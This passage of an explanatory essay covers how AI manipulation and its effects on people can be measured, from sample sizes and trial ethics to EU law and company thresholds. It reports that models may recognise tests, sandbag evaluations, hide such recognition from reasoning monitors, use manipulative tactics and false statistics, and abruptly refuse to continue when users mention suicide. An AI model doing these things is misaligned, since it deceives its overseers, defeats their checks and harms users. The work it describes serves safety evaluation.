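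Recognizing a test can also raise a model's rate. A model that receives a hidden goal, a list of the user's weaknesses and a request to plan its strategy may treat the exchange as fiction in which it plays the villain. Gemini 3 Pro's rate in APE was higher when the instruction mentioned a research study. The researchers removed two sentences at once, so they cannot tell whether the mention of research caused the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that models always behave better when observed.

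Tests of efficacy are somewhat harder for a model to detect, because the participants are real people and write like it. The chatbot's instructions may still reveal the experiment, and the model could then deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A strong effect on people is hard to fake, but a weak effect could reflect either a lack of ability or sandbagging.

Developers look for signs of both problems. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges that required it to work out facts about its own situation and use them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic examined whether the model mentioned being graded during training and whether it might be sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities. Such checks often rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what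 it writes there, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, the absence of any mention does little to show that it didn't.

Researchers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real conversations, or they can study ordinary use, as Anthropic did when it looked for signs of disempowerment. Ordinary use involves no test to recognise, so the count of manipulative replies should be more realistic, but it still doesn't show how the manipulation affected people.

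## What standard of evidence manipulation tests can meet

Counting manipulative replies supports only the easiest of four claims that people make about a model.

| Claim | Design that would support it | Who could run it | Possible before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses manipulative tactics | A count of tactics in its replies | The developer, or anyone with access to the model | Yes |
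| It changes low-stakes choices on average | An experiment that randomly assigns volunteers to the model or a comparison | The developer or outside researchers | Yes |
| It changes serious choices in ordinary use | Random assignment of real users to different versions, with records of what they did | The developer, or researchers working with it | No |
| It contributed to one person's harm | The full transcript and the person's history, read alongside experiments on similar people | A court or clinical investigator with the company's records | No |

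A test can show that a model uses manipulative tactics without showing that they work. A chatbot that persuades volunteers to sign a petition may have no effect on whether patients take their medicine. Even a perfect trial on real users would usually leave a wide range of possible values for the probability that the chatbot changed a particular user's decision.

Akbulut and colleagues explain that pre-release tests focus on what the model writes because developers can observe that reliably. Counting manipulative tactics could replace experiments on people if the tactics strongly predicted effects, but the evidence so far does not show that they do.

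### How many people a study needs

The size of a study depends on how common the outcome is and how much the chatbot changes it. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level). They also want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expect (the power). If p0 is the rate of the outcome without the exposure and p1 is the rate with it, each of two equal groups needs about this many people:

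n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] ÷ (p1 − p0)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance.

Suppose 20% of people would sign a petition after a neutral chat and 39.7% after a persuasive one, a rise of the same size as in the March petition experiment. The term in square brackets is 0.399 and the squared difference is 0.0388, so n = 7.84 × 0.399 ÷ 0.0388, or about 81.

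| Outcome | Rate without | Rate with | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition, large effect | 20% | 39.7% | 81 |
| Agreeing to sign, as in Google DeepMind's policy experiments | 34% | 40% | About 1,000 |
| Stopping a prescribed medicine within a month (invented rates) | 1% | 1.1% | About 163,000 |
| An outcome that affects 1 in 10,000, raised by 13% | 0.01% | 0.0113% | About 9.9 million |

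A developer can easily recruit enough volunteers for the first two rows. The third would require a trial on the product's own users. The outcome in the last row is roughly as rare as death by suicide over a year in the United States, and the 13% is the average rise in suicides after a celebrity's suicide. The last row requires so many participants because the two rates differ by only 13 in a million, and the sample size formula divides by the square of that difference.

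These figures assume that everyone in the exposed group gets the full effect. If only a tenth of users ever discuss anything relevant with the chatbot, and their risk is otherwise average, a 13% rise among them becomes 1.3% across all users. The study would then need more than 900 million people per group. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by assigning users to groups only when a relevant conversation begins, for example when the software first detects signs of distress. People in such conversations are also likely to be at higher risk, which further reduces the number needed.

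Reassuring results require large samples too. To detect that a new model reverses 50% of opposing beliefs when the old one reversed 45%, a developer would need about 1,560 people per model, counting only those who start on the opposite side. The first efficacy test of Gemini 3 Pro was far smaller. Developers should say in advance how large an increase would worry them, and report whether the results rule it out.

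### What researchers may not do

The study in the last row would count about 2,100 deaths, of which about 130 would not have happened without the exposure. No ethics committee should approve a trial that exposes people to a chatbot in order to count those deaths.

Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for American research on people. They therefore measured small losses as an indicator of larger ones. King reports that Google DeepMind is still working out how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs. King also warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

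The people of most concern are the hardest to include in experiments. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to weigh the risks of taking part, and an experimenter who sees a participant deteriorate has to intervene. Excluding such people makes experiments safer, but the average effect among healthy volunteers could be small even if the effect on a vulnerable minority is large.

Asking for consent can also change the effect being measured. In the labelling experiment described earlier, the chatbot moved opinions about half as far when participants could read its instructions. Google DeepMind's researchers avoided this by explaining the deception only afterwards. That is acceptable when a participant might give away part of a £3 bonus, but much harder to justify when they might stop taking a medicine before hearing the explanation.

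### Randomising protection

Researchers can often learn about a harm by randomising something meant to prevent it. Suppose a company suspects that its chatbot worsens users' distress by agreeing with everything they write. It could give a less agreeable version to a randomly chosen half of the users who show signs of distress, and compare how many in each half need emergency treatment for self-harm over the next three months.

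If the rate of emergencies were 0.5% with the ordinary version and 0.4% with the new one, the trial would need about 70,000 people per group. Sampling error aside, it would also show that at least a fifth of the emergencies among users of the ordinary version would not have happened if those users had received the new one. Courts need this comparison with a safer product in a claim about a defective design.

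Such a trial is easiest to defend when experts disagree about which version is better. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* identifies a good candidate. Many chatbots abruptly refuse to continue once a user mentions suicide. This may not be safe, because in psychotherapy, endings that come too early or that the therapist imposes are associated with worse outcomes, and callers to crisis lines often improve while they stay on the line. The article acknowledges that this evidence does not prove that chatbot refusals do harm. It proposes supervised experiments, with consenting participants, on how agreeable a chatbot should be and how it should end a conversation.

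A null result would not show that the chatbot had no influence, since the new feature might be ineffective. If a company is already confident that a feature saves lives, it is wrong to withhold it from half of its users to measure the benefit. But if the company cannot give the feature to everyone at once, it can choose the order by lottery, which makes nobody worse off and still allows a randomised comparison.

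A staggered release usually lasts days or weeks, which is too short to detect a slow decline. For longer effects, a company can keep a randomly chosen holdout group on the old version for several months. If the other users greatly outnumber the holdout group, chance variation among them hardly matters, so the holdout needs only about half as many people as each group would in an equal split. For the outcome that affects 1 in 10,000, the holdout still needs about 4.6 million people.

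People in the holdout group may switch to a rival chatbot or borrow someone else's account, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect. If early results suggest that the old version is more dangerous, the company has to stop the test and move everyone to the new one, even though stopping early makes the estimate less precise. An independent committee should make that decision, because the company has a commercial interest in the result.

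### Access to outcomes

A company can randomise its users and still not know what happened to them. Its records show that a user stopped writing, but not whether they were in hospital, had switched to a rival or had gone on holiday. Linking transcripts to health records, with users' consent, would fill that gap, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends safeguards such as storing names separately and strictly limiting access.

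If the company asks for consent before it assigns the versions, the comparison among those who agree is sound. But people who consent will differ from people who refuse, so the result might not apply to everyone else.

Outside evaluators usually have even less to work with. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most advanced AI models. It promises independent evaluators access to the most capable released version of a model, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning that each version writes before it answers. Evaluators can use these to count tactics and run experiments on volunteers, but they cannot find out whether the model changes serious choices in ordinary use because the promised access does not include records of what happened to users.

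The chapter lists support for outside research into a model's effects as one way companies can monitor the model after release, and gradual release as a possible safeguard. A company could combine the two by choosing the first users at random and letting independent researchers analyse linked outcomes, but the code does not require this.

### Stand-in outcomes

When the outcome is too rare or slow to study directly, researchers can measure something that comes before it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes asking people, after a short conversation, how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could also record how participants slept that night. These outcomes are common and quick to measure, so a trial needs hundreds or thousands of people instead of millions.

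A stand-in has to track the real outcome, and a correlation between the two across individuals doesn't show that it will. After heart attacks, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregularity. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs improved the stand-in, irregular heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

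The petition experiments suggest that changes of opinion may be a similarly poor proxy for actions. A developer who ranked the versions of that chatbot by how much they changed people's opinions would have had little reason to trust that ranking to predict which versions led more people to sign.

The proper way to check whether disturbed sleep predicts hospital admission is to run many randomised comparisons that measure both. If versions that disturb sleep more also lead to more admissions, and by a predictable amount, disturbed sleep is a useful early warning. The same check for suicide would require enormous trials. Emergency treatment for self-harm is a better outcome to measure than sleep or certainty, because it is a serious harm worth preventing whether or not it predicts deaths accurately.

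Results from short conversations also need checking against long ones. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that many multi-turn tests stop at five turns, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. An August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while a later version was more stable. A five-turn test might have rated the two versions as nearly equal.

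### What European law asks for

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems, and its wording is counterfactual. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take one "that they would not have otherwise taken". The decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

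Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a regulator needs only a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The effects need not have happened yet if the system is capable of producing them, judged by scientific knowledge and available information about its real-world use. This standard is much lower than proof of what somebody would have done without the chatbot, which the Act's wording about decisions seems to require if read literally.

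A regulator does not have to show that a certain percentage of people changed their behaviour. The guidelines borrow the idea of an average person from consumer law, where courts judge how a typical consumer would react and can use behavioural research to do so. If a chatbot tailors its manipulation so closely that the average person is a poor guide, the regulator can consider its effect on particular individuals.

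The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them towards dangerous habits, such as strenuous exercise without rest or water. If the company could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the company meant to help. Before any user had a heart attack, an experiment with volunteers could show that people follow this chatbot's advice more than a neutral chatbot's, and medical knowledge could link the advice to heart attacks.

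Experiments with small bonuses support the claim that a technique changes decisions, but not that it is likely to cause significant harm. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions, or harm from outside causes the company could not foresee, such as events in a user's private life. The guidelines also recommend reading the ban narrowly because the penalties are so high, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could demand stronger evidence of causation.

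Unlike Article 5, the code of practice deals with danger to society. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot talking one lonely user out of seeing a doctor would be relevant to Article 5, but would not by itself meet that description.

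For each of these four risks, companies must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. They may also base the levels on how often the model tends to behave harmfully. They must leave a safety margin for testing errors and use methods that reduce the chance of a model hiding its abilities. Under the code, precaution matters most where science cannot yet fully assess a risk.

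The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Four weeks is enough to count tactics and run a large experiment on volunteers. It is too short to repeat the months-long follow-ups that showed how quickly persuasion fades, or to find out whether daily use has a cumulative effect.

### Thresholds set by companies

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation and labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes situations, enough that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. When Google introduced this category in September 2025, Google DeepMind said its new tests would include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

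The framework defines added harm relative to a counterfactual world without generative AI, so static information is a more relevant comparison than another chatbot. But the threshold gives no figure for how far beliefs must move, in how many people or for how long. Two experts could agree on every result in the nine experiments and still disagree about whether Gemini 3 Pro had crossed it. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. Publishing a figure would not remove the need for judgement, but it would make it harder for the company to move the threshold after seeing the results.

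Google's threshold also concerns misuse, where somebody deliberately uses the model to manipulate others, so it is a poor fit for an ordinary assistant that gradually leads one user into a bad decision. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for one company's release, because a user could go elsewhere. But if every company reasoned this way, each could treat its own contribution as small while the total harm was large.

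OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, but the company removed it from that list in April 2025. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

There is a case for this decision, because the framework concentrates on severe harms and a persuasive chatbot is less likely to cause a sudden catastrophe than one that helps make a biological weapon. But rules about political campaigns do little to protect a person who asks for advice about their marriage or their medicine. Investigations of misuse begin after something has gone wrong, whereas a threshold can require a company to test a model and add safeguards before anyone uses it.

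### Acting on tactics alone

Regulators and developers often have to decide what to do about a model when they have only a count of its manipulative tactics. One reason to act immediately is the number of people a model can affect. If a chatbot with 100 million users raised a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 by 13%, it would cause 1,300 additional deaths a year. No experiment before release could detect this, and a trial after release would need millions of people and take months. Requiring proof of harm before acting would mean allowing many of those deaths.

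Another reason to act is that even a failed attempt at manipulation is what Akbulut and colleagues call a process harm. On this view, a count of manipulative tactics measures misconduct directly, so it doesn't have to predict the tactics' effects. Similarly, we don't usually ask for evidence that a doctor's lies changed a patient's decision before telling the doctor to stop.

The argument against counting manipulative tactics is that it can penalise talk that has no effect or that helps. A chatbot that warns someone that taking two medicines together could kill them is appealing to fear, with good reason. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, tripling the rate of tactics did not clearly increase persuasion. Researchers also disagree about what manipulation is. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) cite an account of AI manipulation based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, only some of which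 a reader can judge from a transcript.

Counting tactics can also miss important forms of persuasion. Google DeepMind's list of eight tactics does not cover ordinary false statistics, yet the most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 opinion experiments made many factual claims, and a substantial share of those claims were inaccurate. To lower its count, a developer could train a model to avoid the listed tactics without making it any more honest. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a similar problem with fixed sets of test questions, which lose their value once developers train models on them.

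How strong the evidence needs to be should depend on how much harm the action would do if the suspicion were wrong. Users lose almost nothing when a chatbot stops inventing deadlines or making false promises, so a reliable count of these behaviours is enough reason to fix them. Withholding a model, or stopping it from discussing suicide at all, could hurt people it would have helped, and experts have badly misjudged a chatbot's effect from its behaviour. Those decisions need experiments that measure what people do. When a behaviour is common but its effects are unknown, a regulator could require the developer to release the model in randomised stages and measure serious outcomes, with an agreed point at which the release must stop.
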